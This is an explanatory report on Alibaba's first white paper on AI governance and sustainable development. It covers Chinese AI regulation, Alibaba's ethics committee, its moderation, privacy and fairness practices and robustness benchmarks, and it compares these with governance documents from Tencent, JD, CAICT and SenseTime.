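# Alibaba's First White Paper on AI Governance and Sustainable Development

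## Where the white paper came from

The *White Paper on AI Governance and Sustainable Development Practice* (人工智能治理与可持续发展实践白皮书) is an account by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, of how it governs its own artificial intelligence. Alibaba published it in 2022, or just possibly in the first weeks of 2023, and it was the first of several such papers from the company. The paper is interesting mainly for its timing. In 2022 Alibaba's AI mostly ranked products, chose recommendations and screened listings; the company did not launch its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, until April 2023. The Chinese government had just written its first binding rules for ranking and recommendation systems, and the companies that ran them had to work out how to comply in daily operation.

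A search for the white paper's Chinese title turns up no public copy. Outsiders have to rely on a single press report that names the paper and on laws, announcements and company reports from the same period. Those other documents show what Alibaba was doing at the time, but not what it wrote in the paper.

### The laboratory

Alibaba announced its Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory (AAIG) on 13 July 2021, according to Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory*. The Chinese name translates as "AI governance and sustainable development laboratory". The launch announcement, carried by the Hong Kong brokerage uSMART as *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, uses "sustainable" to describe AI that is also reliable, trustworthy and usable, with no environmental sense. The laboratory's purpose was commercial as much as scientific. It was meant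 to build trust in the digital economy, punish behaviour that harms merchants and users, protect innovation, and support the "sustained and healthy development" of the platform economy.

That last phrase was close to official language. In March 2021 the Communist Party's top economic commission had called for the platform economy to develop in a healthy way, and in April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants to stay off rival platforms. Alibaba did not connect the laboratory with the fine, but the announcement came three months later and contained little that a regulator would have objected to.

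The research programme had six parts, which introduce most of the terms used in the white paper's field. Multi-modal fusion analysis means judging text, pictures and sound together. It helps with content safety, the detection and removal of illegal or harmful material on a platform, because a seller of banned goods can put a harmless caption under a photograph that shows them. Adversarial learning trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. This is meant to improve robustness, the model's ability to stay accurate when its inputs are noisy, unusual or tampered with. Causal networks represent which factors cause which others, while an ordinary statistical model captures only that they occur together. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and reward while reacting to one another, which suits a marketplace where cheats adapt to each new filter.

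The other two parts were algorithmic fairness and interpretability. Algorithmic fairness means that a ranking or decision system should not disadvantage people or merchants without good reason. Cheng Li, then Alibaba's chief technology officer, gave an example in an interview with the company's news site, Alizila, titled *Alibaba's CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*. If a shopping platform ranks goods by how often people click on them and how often those clicks lead to a sale, shops that already sell well rise to the top and get more visitors, clicks and sales. New shops sink further whatever the quality of their goods, although nobody designed the system to hurt them. Cheng called this the Matthew effect, and also complained that the "black box" of deep learning makes it hard for people to step in. Work on interpretability, or explainable AI, aims to show which inputs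 or causes led a model to its output.

The two reports roughly agree on the laboratory's size. Synced counts 120 researchers, and uSMART counts more than a hundred algorithm engineers. They differ on what the number 200 refers to. The English report says the laboratory is "tackling over 200 AI applications". The Chinese one says that a single product, a service called Green Net (绿网) that recognises risky content, was running in 200 settings and had served more than 10,000 corporate customers. The Chinese wording is more specific and probably more reliable. If so, AAIG was in large part the engineering team behind a working moderation service, and it also did research. It existed before its launch, since it had already released a benchmark with Tsinghua University in June for attacks on AI models and defences against them.

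### The rules a platform had to meet

Over the next eighteen months, four sets of rules took effect that any Alibaba paper on AI governance would have had to consider.

The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021. Under Article 24, a company that makes automated decisions about people must keep those decisions transparent and fair, may not charge customers unreasonably different prices, and must give people a way to refuse marketing based on their personal traits. Article 58 also requires the largest platforms to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and to publish regular reports on how they protect personal data.

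Such a law raises the value of privacy-preserving computation, which means techniques for computing on data without exposing the underlying records. Alibaba's *环境、社会和治理报告* (2023), its environmental, social and governance report for the year to March 2023, lists three of them. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result from encrypted or split-up inputs that none of them can read in full. In federated learning, each participant trains the model locally and passes on only the changes to the model. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot inspect.

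The algorithm recommendation rules, in force from 1 March 2022, affected the core of Alibaba's business. A platform had to tell users that it was using recommendation algorithms, explain the basic principles, and let people switch personalised recommendation off. It could not use its knowledge of customers' habits to impose unreasonable prices on them. Providers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules also required every provider to have an internal system for ethics review. Alibaba reports that it responded with its own management rules, aimed at fair and transparent algorithms.

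Later that month the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on strengthening the ethical governance of science and technology. An "opinion" is a policy instruction that carries no fines, but companies do not treat it as optional. The opinions made companies responsible for the ethics of their own research, and required organisations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up an ethics review committee if their research touched sensitive areas. Less than six months later Alibaba formed its Technology Ethics Committee (科技伦理治理委员会), chaired by Cheng, with seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy and a set of six principles. Cheng did not mention the opinions in the Alizila interview, but the timing makes them the most likely prompt for the committee. The algorithm rules also gave Alibaba a reason to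 form one.

The deep synthesis rules came last, taking effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. It overlaps heavily with AIGC (AI-generated content), the usual Chinese name for generative AI and its output. Providers had to check users' identities and label synthetic material, conspicuously where it might mislead the public. A service for editing faces or voices also had to prompt its users to get the consent of the person shown or heard. The Cyberspace Administration had circulated a draft in January 2022 and issued the final text that November, so the white paper could reflect either the draft or the settled rules, depending on the month in which it was finished. The issue would have been familiar in either case, since Cheng was already answering questions about deepfakes when the committee was formed.

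Chinese policy writing groups most of these demands under "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is reliable, explainable, fair, protective of privacy, and accountable when it goes wrong. The term is international, but its institutional sponsor in China was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute that publishes annual AI white papers and runs assessments. CAICT's *人工智能白皮书* (2022), published that April, describes responsible and trustworthy AI as a matter of consensus. It presents the next task as applying abstract principles at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to operation. Alibaba put "practice" (实践) in the title of its own paper, which suggests that it wanted to show it was doing this.

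It is debatable how willingly companies took this on. *Chinese internet giants highlight 'tech for social good' at AI expo* (2022), an article in the state-run Global Times, linked the industry's new interest in social responsibility to a regulatory campaign that had ended in fines and orders to correct problems. It quoted Wu Qi of the Wuxi Institute of Digital Economy, who said companies were acting with regulators' requirements in mind but could also find new business. Another analyst, Chen Jia, thought it was "not just a passive choice". Alibaba's record is consistent with either view. It had fairness and robustness on a research agenda before even a draft of the algorithm rules existed, but it formed its ethics committee only after the central authorities had asked for such bodies.

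### When it appeared and who wrote it

The press report that names the white paper dates from December 2023, when Alibaba launched its second one, on generative AI. Huanqiu's *阿里发布AIGC白皮书 AI发展要"防火墙+天花板"双管齐下* (2023) states that in 2022 Alibaba set up the Technology Ethics Committee and published the white paper, which it calls the first of its kind in China. The year comes at the start of the sentence, so it most naturally applies to both events. The article also describes 2023 as the second year in a row that Alibaba had published an AI white paper, which again puts the first in 2022. Both statements probably come from Alibaba's own publicity, so they count as one source.

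If that sentence lists events in order, the paper came out after the committee was formed. Alizila reports that the committee was founded on "Friday" but gives no date. On Thursday 1 September 2022, Global Times reported from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that several senior Alibaba executives would attend a forum the next day on the responsibilities of technology in the digital age. The committee therefore very likely launched on 2 September, and the white paper came out some time in the following four months.

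Two pieces of evidence suggest a slightly later date. In *Building secure, trusted AI*, a China Daily report on a speech by Alibaba's chairman, Zhang Yong, Ma (2023) wrote that the company had introduced principles for the responsible use of AI "in January". The six principles cannot have first appeared then, because Cheng had already listed them when the committee was formed. The simpler explanation is that Ma meant the internal rules for ethics review (科技伦理审查管理规范), which Alibaba issued in January 2023 and describes as guiding principles for such reviews in its businesses. However, the qualities that Ma says the January principles stressed (usefulness, reliability and trustworthiness) are almost word for word the ones AAIG adopted as its aims in 2021, and a white paper on AAIG's subject would have been a natural place to repeat them.

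The other is the count of years in Li's *阿里巴巴联合上海人工智能实验室发布AI白皮书*, which describes Alibaba's 2026 paper as the fourth year running of published results on AI governance. That would put the first year at 2023, not 2022. Perhaps Alibaba's publicists were counting from the generative AI paper. A white paper finished in 2022 and released in January 2023 would also explain the discrepancy, although no source describes such a release. On present evidence, 2022 is the year to use, and the paper probably dates from between September 2022 and January 2023.

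The authorship is even less certain. Huanqiu credits the first paper to Alibaba but gives no author, launch event, length or list of chapters. It names the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state standards body, as co-publisher of the 2023 paper but mentions no partner for the first, which suggests that Alibaba published that one alone.

Within Alibaba, the title points to AAIG. Without the words for "practice white paper", it reads 人工智能治理与可持续发展, which is the laboratory's name without the word "laboratory". This strongly suggests that the paper presented AAIG's work, but it doesn't establish who drafted it. The other candidate is AliResearch, Alibaba's policy research institute. A biography of one of its directors, Fu Hongyu, on the University of Hong Kong's social sciences site lists a report by Fu called "Sustainable Development and Governance of AI", which is nearly the white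 paper's title with its two halves reversed. The biography gives no date for the report, which could be a separate AliResearch study with a similar name.

Fu was working on the subject at the time. As deputy director of AliResearch's data economy centre, Fu spoke at the Shanghai conference in September 2022 about how search algorithms affect privacy and how pricing algorithms affect consumers' rights, and urged companies to improve their technology for handling AI risks, according to Global Times.

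Crediting the first white paper to either the laboratory or the institute alone may also be too simple, because the same people hold roles in several of these bodies. Cai (2026) reported in *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇* that by July 2026 Fu was running AliResearch's AI governance centre and heading the ethics committee's research group. Xue Hui, whom Li names as AAIG's director, presented the 2023 white paper as a member of the ethics committee and a researcher in Alibaba's security department. If the company already worked this way in 2022, a mixed group most likely wrote the first white paper, with AAIG's engineers supplying the practices and AliResearch's policy staff supplying the framework around them.

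## What the white paper commits Alibaba to, and how the practices work

Alibaba's *2022 Environmental, Social, and Governance Report*, dated August 2022, gives the fullest description of the white paper's contents. In the report, Alibaba announced that it would release the paper in September, jointly with CAICT. The paper was therefore most likely published that month, and CAICT was probably a co-publisher, although Huanqiu mentioned no partner when it looked back on the first paper in 2023.

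Alibaba promised that the white paper would explain in detail how a company can govern AI, and named four subjects: data security and privacy protection, consumer rights and fairness, the governance of deep synthesis, and the safety of autonomous driving. Autonomous driving was relevant to Alibaba because it was already running small driverless delivery vehicles on university campuses. The list ends with "among others", and the finished paper may have departed from the plan. Still, these are the only subjects that any evidence ties to the white paper itself, and Alibaba did not say in advance what it would commit to on any of them.

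A diagram next to this announcement comes closest to stating the paper's principles. It places four qualities beside the paper's Chinese title: "available", "reliable", "credible" and "controllable". In the accompanying text, Alibaba attributes the same four to its Technology Ethics Committee. The first three repeat the aims that AAIG adopted in 2021, allowing for differences in translation, and "controllable" is new. Alibaba does not define it there, but in Chinese policy writing the word usually means that people can supervise a system and step in when it goes wrong.

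### The ethics committee and its six principles

The committee also had a longer list of six principles, which Cheng Li gave to Alizila at the launch. AI should be "human-centric", inclusive and honest, safe and reliable, protective of privacy, and trustworthy, with someone accountable for it. The sixth principle was that Alibaba should work openly and with others. No source lists these principles as part of the white paper, although the list and the paper would have appeared within weeks of each other if Alibaba kept to its schedule.

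The six principles are aims. "Human-centric" rules nothing out, so nobody could show that Alibaba had broken it. The privacy principle has more content, but most of it comes from the Personal Information Protection Law. Alibaba also said that the committee would write rules and accountability mechanisms for algorithms and privacy, and that every business unit had designated staff for privacy and data security. Outsiders can check much less than Alibaba describes. A merchant on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, can see whether an order still shows the buyer's phone number, and a programmer can download AAIG's robustness software and rerun its tests. But nobody outside the company can see what happens when the committee objects to a product.

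The seven outside experts sit on the committee with people from Alibaba's legal and compliance teams and from DAMO Academy, its research division. Cheng called the committee "a gatekeeper for tech innovation", but Alibaba did not state in the interview or the ESG report whether the committee could block a product, which projects it had to review, or how its members would vote. Alibaba was much more specific about its Risk Management Committee, which meets every month, calls special meetings for urgent problems and reports to the chief executive. This may be partly because the ethics committee was new.

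The committee's chair, Cheng, was also Alibaba's chief technology officer. A chief technology officer can order engineers to change a system, which a panel of philosophers and lawyers cannot do, but Cheng was also responsible for much of the technology that the committee would review. Alibaba has kept this arrangement. Huanqiu's *阿里巴巴发布AI向善行动报告 AI向善是技术走向成熟的试炼场* (2025) reports that Wu Zeming held both posts in November 2025. The outside members are the obvious check on a chair in that position, so it matters whether they can outvote the insiders.

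### Content safety

AAIG's product in this area was its moderation service, Green Net (绿网). uSMART reported that it was used in 200 settings and had 10,000 corporate customers. These figures measure how widely organisations used the service, not how well it worked. They come from the laboratory's launch notice, and it is unclear whether the white paper repeated them.

Moderation services of this kind usually score each listing or post for each type of risk. The platform removes items with very high scores, publishes those with very low ones and sends the doubtful cases to human reviewers. Alibaba has not described Green Net's thresholds.

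The wildlife trade illustrates the task. In its ESG report, Alibaba says that it bans the sale of more than 30,000 species of animals and plants, and that AI helps it find suspicious text, pictures, videos and livestreams. It also cooperates with law enforcement and encourages users to report what the software misses. Since 2020, Taobao has shown educational material and legal alternatives to users who search for "ivory" or "rhinoceros horns". Alibaba calls this the GreenNet Initiative, but does not connect it with AAIG's service of almost the same name. Keyword matching alone would not be enough to police listings, because "ivory" is also a colour and smugglers can avoid the word.

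Alibaba gives no detection rate for illegal listings. The report's 99% accuracy figure for wildlife is for a system that identifies 24 species in a nature reserve in Sichuan, trained on about 280,000 photographs. That figure doesn't show how well Alibaba detects illegal listings, because sellers can disguise them to evade the software.

Even an excellent filter can flag more legal items than illegal ones when illegal items are rare. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 of 1,000,000 items were illegal, a filter that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 950 illegal items and 9,990 legal ones.

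| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illegal items | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legal items | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 9 in every 100 flagged items are illegal, so a platform that deleted everything the filter flagged would take down more than ten legal items for each illegal one. Even if engineers cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level, the filter would still flag 999 legal items along with 950 illegal ones. This is why platforms keep human reviewers, who in this example check about 11,000 items instead of a million. The reviewers never see the 50 illegal items the filter misses, so the platform also needs reports from users.

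Deep synthesis, which the white paper was due to cover, poses a different problem because a fake video of a real person may contain no banned goods or forbidden words. Cheng acknowledged to Alizila that such videos could ruin reputations, but in reply he cited only an "AI governance framework" that Alibaba had proposed and described no detection method or test result.

### Privacy

The white paper also lists privacy among its subjects, but the best-documented privacy practice is described in the same interview. In 2022 Taobao introduced a service that hides buyers' phone numbers when they contact merchants or delivery companies. Before that, a seller could keep the number from an order and use it for advertising or pass it on.

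Cheng did not explain the mechanism, but such services generally give the seller a temporary number in place of the buyer's real one. Calls to the temporary number ring the buyer's phone until that number expires. A courier still needs an address, a buyer can still reveal the real number in a chat, and a seller may be unable to call about a fault once the temporary number has expired. Taobao still holds the real number, so the service protects buyers from merchants and couriers but not from a leak at the platform. Cheng gave no figures on how many buyers used the service or on any change in unwanted calls.

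Privacy-preserving computation is meant to stop data from leaking while someone is analysing it. In its simplest form, secure multi-party computation splits numbers into parts. Suppose three retailers want to know their total number of fraudulent returns, but none will reveal its own. A retailer with 40 splits the figure into random parts, say 17, 61 and −38, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other two do the same. Each retailer then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the total.

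The method hides the inputs, but people can sometimes work them out from the result. If only two retailers took part, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. The method also does not settle whether a company should have collected the records at all.

Cheng promised more investment in these techniques but gave no amount or date. Alibaba's cloud business offers "confidential computing" in hardware, virtualisation and applications, which protects a customer's data while a program is processing it. This supports a data protection initiative the company launched in 2015, which promised that cloud customers own their data and that the provider may not use it for other purposes. The report describes the technology's purpose but gives no measurements of its speed or resistance to attack.

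Alibaba gives one example of limiting data collection, a scheme called Carbon88 that estimates the carbon emissions its app users avoid through greener choices. Users have to opt in, and Alibaba promises to collect data only for that calculation. More than 20 million people had taken part by July 2022. Users can see whether Alibaba asked their permission, but they have to trust what the company says about how it uses the data afterwards.

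### Fairness to merchants

The announcement of the white paper mentions "consumer rights and fairness", but the fairness measures Alibaba has described in any detail concern merchants and come from Cheng's interview. A discussion of consumer fairness would more naturally cover practices such as charging regular customers more, which Chinese law had recently restricted, so it is unclear whether the white paper discussed merchant ranking at all.

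Ranking shops by sales can keep a new shop behind an established one even when their products are equally good. Suppose two shops sell equally good kettles, and one in fifty visitors to each shop buys one. The established shop gets 900 of the day's 1,000 visitors and makes 18 sales, while the new shop gets 100 and makes two. If the platform divides the next day's visitors in proportion to sales, the split will again be nine to one.

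Cheng's complaint was about click and conversion rates. Ranking by these ought to help the new shop more than ranking by totals would, since both shops sell to 2% of their visitors, but rates might still favour top sellers. A shop with no visitors has no rate, and the new shop's rate is unreliable because it has had only 100 visitors, so chance could easily have given it no sales, or four. People also click more on products at the top of the page, which inflates those products' click rates. Cheng also blamed poor training data, weak algorithm design and too little awareness of AI governance.

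Alibaba's simplest remedy is a separate section for new products, where they don't have to compete with older items that already have sales records. The section brings new products some visitors, so Alibaba can begin to learn whether people want them. Cheng said that Alibaba had also developed ways to make search results more diverse and to promote stores from new merchants.

The more ambitious remedy is a model that predicts which new products from small merchants are likely to grow. The platform sends extra visitors to the products that score well. The model uses multi-modal transfer learning. "Multi-modal" means that it combines several kinds of data, which for a product would typically include pictures and text. "Transfer learning" means that it applies what it has learned on one task to another where data are scarce, in this case products with hardly any sales history.

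This could reproduce some of the unfairness it is meant to correct. A model trained on past successes will tend to give higher scores to new goods that resemble old best-sellers, and an unusual product may score badly because it lacks precedents. The new-products section also has a weakness, because famous brands launch new products too, and Cheng did not mention any rule that reserves the space for small merchants.

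Cheng gave no measured results either. A convincing test would give extra exposure to some new shops at random, withhold it from others and compare their sales several months later. Even comparing the share of visitors who reached new merchants before and after the change would help. Only Alibaba has the data to show whether its section for new products changed which merchants make the sales.

### Robustness and explainable AI

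Outsiders can check more about robustness than about any other area, although nothing links the published results to the white paper. The laboratory's early contribution was the Adversarial Benchmark, developed with Tsinghua, which runs many models through the same attacks and compares how often they still answer correctly. Synced called it the first "offense-defense" platform for AI but gave no scores. That claim would hold only under a narrow definition, because *RobustBench* (2020), a project by university researchers, had introduced a standard benchmark for attacks on image models eight months earlier.

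Detailed results are available for EasyRobust, a free software library for training and testing image-recognition models. The Alibaba Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory lists the library on its public code page. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes 27 methods for making models more robust and more than 20 downloadable trained models. Most of the team worked at Alibaba, with one member at Tsinghua and another at Zhejiang University.

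The team's main test uses 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs of everyday things. Software makes changes to each picture that are meant to mislead the model but are too small for most people to notice. It tries several kinds of alteration and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets all of them right. To prepare a model, the team used adversarial training, which repeatedly generates altered pictures that the model gets wrong and adjusts the model until it gets more of them right.

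The best model classified 75.05% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 47.42% of those altered to fool it, a drop of more than a third. ResNet101, an older design, scored 69.51% and 41.04%. The scores on altered pictures are respectable, since a model that hasn't been trained to resist such changes typically fails on almost all of them.

EasyRobust also tests models on pictures that are difficult even though no attacker has altered them. Its seven collections include blurred and noisy photographs, sketches, cartoons, and objects against strange backgrounds. Mao and colleagues report that their best model has a mean corruption error of 31.4 on the collection with blur, noise and bad weather. Lower scores are better, and an early neural network scores 100.

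The scores deserve more trust than those from a company's own test, because EasyRobust uses pictures and attacks that outside researchers had already standardised. The *RobustBench* team adopted those attacks because developers' own evaluations are error-prone and often overstate robustness. The team also warned that developers might tune new defences to the standard attacks, so it invited outsiders to try attacks designed for a particular model. A model that copes with altered ImageNet photographs of everyday objects may still miss a banned product in a Taobao seller's photograph. Neither the launch notice nor the ESG report contains a comparable score for Green Net.

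Explainable AI is harder to assess because a plausible explanation can be wrong. EasyRobust includes tools that take a picture and a model's answer and produce a heat map of the areas that contributed most to that answer. If a model labels a photograph "dog" and the heat map highlights the grass, an engineer has reason to suspect that the model is relying on the grass instead of the dog. Other tools in the library show how small a change would be enough to alter the model's answer. These tools help engineers find mistakes, but a heat map that highlights the right part of a photograph does not prove that the model used it for a good reason.

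Cheng told Alizila that Alibaba had published several papers on explainable AI, covering causal models and "white-box" models, whose workings people can inspect directly. The company was exploring their use in risk assessment and was already using explainable AI to forecast electricity consumption for power grids and renewable-energy plants. A grid operator could use an explanation to see whether a forecast rose because of the weather or a faulty reading. Cheng offered no evidence that the explanations were accurate or led to better decisions, and did not mention any tool merchants could use to find out why their shops had fallen in Taobao's search results.

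## How it compares with other Chinese companies' documents

Chinese companies had been publishing AI principles for about four years when Alibaba's white paper came out. Tencent, the games and messaging company, was among the earliest. In late 2018 its founder and chief executive, Pony Ma, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, according to the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019).

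Three of those words match the four qualities that Alibaba printed beside its white paper's title; Alibaba's fourth is "credible" instead of "comprehensible". SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed AI software company, published a white paper in September 2022. SenseTime ranks AI governance at four levels, 可用, 可靠, 可控 and 可信, which appear to be Alibaba's four words in a different order.

However, the companies use the word 可用 ("available") to promise different things. The Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy research arm, explains it as bringing AI to as many people as possible and keeping its algorithms fair. SenseTime uses it for a system that performs well enough for its setting. A medical scanner that works very well but that only rich hospitals can afford would meet SenseTime's definition but not Tencent's. Alibaba's laboratory used 可用 in its 2021 launch notice, where it could have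 either meaning.

"Comprehensible" is the most demanding of Tencent's four principles. The institute wants companies to explain decisions that AI makes or assists, and to let people challenge them and obtain relief if they are harmed. It does not ask for full technical disclosure, because different people need different information and companies have intellectual property to protect. A merchant whose shop had dropped in a ranking could invoke this principle, but Tencent named no body to hear the complaint, and it listed audits, impact assessments and ethics boards only as "potential mechanisms". According to the World Economic Forum article, Miying, Tencent's system for spotting early signs of cancer in medical images, has detected hundreds of thousands of high-risk cases, but the article gives no error rate.

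### JD, CAICT and outside testing

JD Explore Academy, the research arm of Alibaba's online shopping rival JD, published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* with CAICT, a government institute. The paper came out on 9 July 2021, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers*. Alibaba announced AAIG four days later, and planned to publish its own paper with CAICT in 2022, as JD had already done.

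The JD paper is more about the whole field than about one company. Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), lists the paper's five characteristics of trustworthy AI: reliability and control, transparency and explanation, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness. He found that they matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly. The paper's recommendations are less standard. CAICT and JD recommended more legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence. They also recommended wider use of federated learning and of differential privacy, which adds small random errors to results so that nobody can work out one person's record.

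Sheehan considered the paper's emphasis on testing one of its most promising proposals. CAICT had opened an evaluation programme in April 2021 and invited companies to submit their products. Sheehan expected the early tests to be crude but thought they could become a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance. According to CAICT's April 2022 white paper, an industry alliance had already published a first round of assessments in 2020, covering 16 commercial systems from 11 companies. The white paper gives no scores for them, so readers cannot tell how hard the assessment was to pass.

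CAICT's 2022 paper surveys AI technology, industry and policy, so it doesn't describe an internal review body. It names Megvii and Tencent among the companies with governance principles, and Huawei and JD among those with tools for making AI more trustworthy. Alibaba appears in neither list, although CAICT mentions its large AI model and its fashion dataset elsewhere. The lists are only examples, but the omission is consistent with Alibaba not forming its ethics committee until September 2022.

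CAICT also pointed out that robustness, fairness and explainability can conflict, so improving one in isolation may make another worse. This problem is often hard to see in a list of principles. Tencent and SenseTime both call for fair and reliable systems, but neither says which should take priority when the two conflict.

CAICT also complained that laws in several countries required people to grade AI systems by risk without providing a workable method. It proposed sorting systems by how independently they act and how much harm they could do. SenseTime had built a grading scheme for its own products.

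### SenseTime's annual report

SenseTime (2022) announced its white paper, "AI Governance for Balanced Development", on 5 September, after launching it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In the subtitle of the Chinese edition, *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书* (2022), SenseTime calls it the company's annual report on AI ethics governance. SenseTime wrote that it wanted the public to understand and supervise this work. An annual report suits that aim better than a one-off paper because readers can compare one year with the next.

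SenseTime's three ethical principles are that AI should be human-centred, that people should keep control of the technology, and that development should be sustainable. "Sustainable" here covers society, the economy, culture and the environment, which is broader than AAIG's use of the word. SenseTime turns the principles into eight requirements for product design, some of them fairly concrete. For example, people must be able to stop a product and take over if it fails. The company must tell users about a product's limits and known risks, and engineers must be able to trace a result back to the model and data that produced it.

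The review process begins by placing each product at one of five levels:

- E0 products contain no machine learning.
- E1 products have no obvious effect on safety, personal rights, fair markets, public security or the environment.
- E2 products could affect one of these indirectly, or have an important potential effect.
- E3 products affect one of them directly.
- E4 products break the law or SenseTime's principles, and the company prohibits them.

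Product teams can first check their own work with a self-assessment tool. Every AI product then goes through ethics review when the project starts, before release and during operation. Reviewers can reject a proposal, stop a project or withdraw a product from sale. Alibaba had published nothing as specific about the powers of its Technology Ethics Committee.

SenseTime's ethics committee dates from January 2020, more than two and a half years before Alibaba's. It has four internal members and two from outside, and a company vice-president chairs it. If it decides by simple majority, the insiders can outvote the outside members. Alibaba's seven outside experts look stronger by comparison, but Alibaba has not disclosed how many insiders serve with them.

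SenseTime also describes its technical tools in some detail. A "model check-up" platform attacks each model, in some tests with access to its inner workings and in others with access only to its answers. The platform also tests models with altered physical objects and looks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Engineers use a repair module to strengthen models that fall short, and an "AI firewall" is meant to block hostile inputs once the system is running. The company concludes that its testing has made all its commercial algorithms trustworthy and controllable, but it gives no scores. AAIG's later EasyRobust results are more useful in this respect, though they cover research models and not Alibaba's products.

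SenseTime also doesn't report how many products it reviewed, how many fell into each risk level, or whether it ever stopped one. Readers would have learned more about the committee from the number of rejected projects than from the description of its powers. The only product case in the paper is a robot that plays Chinese chess with children. SenseTime praises the robot's millimetre precision and 26 levels of difficulty but omits its risk level and what the reviewers asked. The company also sells city management systems, and an account of a review of one of those would have been much more informative.

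SenseTime's outside checks are narrow. It holds international certificates for information security and personal data handling, and a specialist certificate for face authentication. An auditor can confirm that a company controls access to its data without judging whether it should sell a particular product. SenseTime also cites awards for its governance work, which are weaker evidence than an audit.

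SenseTime argues that some users mistake temporary technical problems for lasting governance problems, for example when they take a new system's poor recognition for algorithmic discrimination. This suggests how the company might receive complaints. Users will sometimes be wrong, but if a system recognises one group of people less well than another, that group is at a disadvantage whether or not engineers expect to fix the problem.

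The table sets these documents beside what Alibaba had made public about its own governance by the end of 2022.

| Issuer and date | Principles | Internal review | Technical tools | Results and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Research Institute, from 2018 | Available, reliable, comprehensible, controllable | Ethics boards suggested, none named | Audits and testing recommended | No test results |
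| CAICT and JD Explore Academy, July 2021 | Five characteristics of trustworthy AI | Not a company ethics report | Federated learning, differential privacy | CAICT's separate testing programme |
| CAICT, April 2022 | Trustworthy AI at every stage of a system's life | Not a company document | Survey of the field | 16 systems from 11 companies assessed, no scores |
| SenseTime, September 2022 | Human-centred, controllable, sustainable | Six-member committee; reviewers can stop products | Model check-up, repair module, AI firewall | Security and privacy certificates, no test scores |
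| Alibaba, 2021–2022 | Available, reliable, credible, controllable | Committee with seven outside experts, powers not stated | Green Net, Adversarial Benchmark | Usage figures for Green Net, no error rates |

### Was Alibaba's paper the first in China?

Alibaba's 2022 white paper, which Huanqiu called the first of its kind in China, followed other Chinese white papers on similar subjects. The JD paper on trustworthy AI was a year older. CAICT was already citing an "AI Governance White Paper" in April 2022, and SenseTime had published an "AI Sustainable Development White Paper", which a United Nations guide to AI strategy listed before September 2022.

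It is also doubtful that Alibaba was the first company to describe its own practice. It planned to publish in September 2022, the same month SenseTime released a detailed account of its committee, review process and tools. If Alibaba kept to its plan and launched its paper at the same Shanghai conference, the two documents appeared within days of each other. If it published any later, SenseTime was first.

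The claim that Alibaba's white paper was China's first could still be true in two narrower senses. Huanqiu's Chinese wording places "first in China" directly before the full title, and the paper may well have been the first to combine governance, sustainable development and practice in its name, though that would be trivial. More interestingly, Alibaba may have been the first big Chinese shopping platform to devote a white paper to governing its own AI, because JD's covered a wider subject and had a government co-author. None of the documents from these years contradicts this, but Huanqiu did not make that claim. Huanqiu has also used the label freely, describing a 2025 Alibaba report as the first of its type from a Chinese technology company.

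### What such papers are for

A white paper lets a company show officials that it has understood what they want. In September 2021 a national committee on AI governance issued the *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, a set of ethical norms for AI, with six basic requirements: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, control and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy. Alibaba's six principles include counterparts to all of these except ethical literacy, which SenseTime addresses with staff training and a weekly bulletin on AI governance. The committee had also paired governance with sustainability before Alibaba did. Its earlier principles, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), called for "reliable, and controllable" AI and for sustainable development.

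Company practice also feeds into technical standards. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) included examples of how leading Chinese technology companies used AI. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group* lists an employee of SenseTime's Shanghai subsidiary among the deputy leaders of a Chinese standards group on trustworthy AI, alongside people from two other companies. A company that has written down its procedures can contribute them when such a group drafts a standard. It also has a commercial reason to take part, since a standard close to its own practice will cost it less to meet.

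The third audience is customers. SenseTime calls the trust of users and the market its "lifeline" and published its report in English as well as Chinese. CAICT described the alliance's assessments as a useful reference for buyers choosing an AI system. Alibaba sells cloud computing and moderation services to other businesses, so a white paper could serve the same purpose.

### The argument over voluntary principles

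The usual criticism of such documents is that nobody can enforce them, and SenseTime itself provides supporting evidence. It cites an IBM survey in which more than half of the organisations had published or endorsed ethical principles for AI, but fewer than a quarter had put them into practice. SenseTime says this is because ethics work overlaps with the duties of existing security and data teams, business units may neglect it when they see no short-term gain, and companies lack agreed standards. The Tencent Research Institute likewise called ethics "just the beginning" of a range of rules that should extend to regulations and criminal law.

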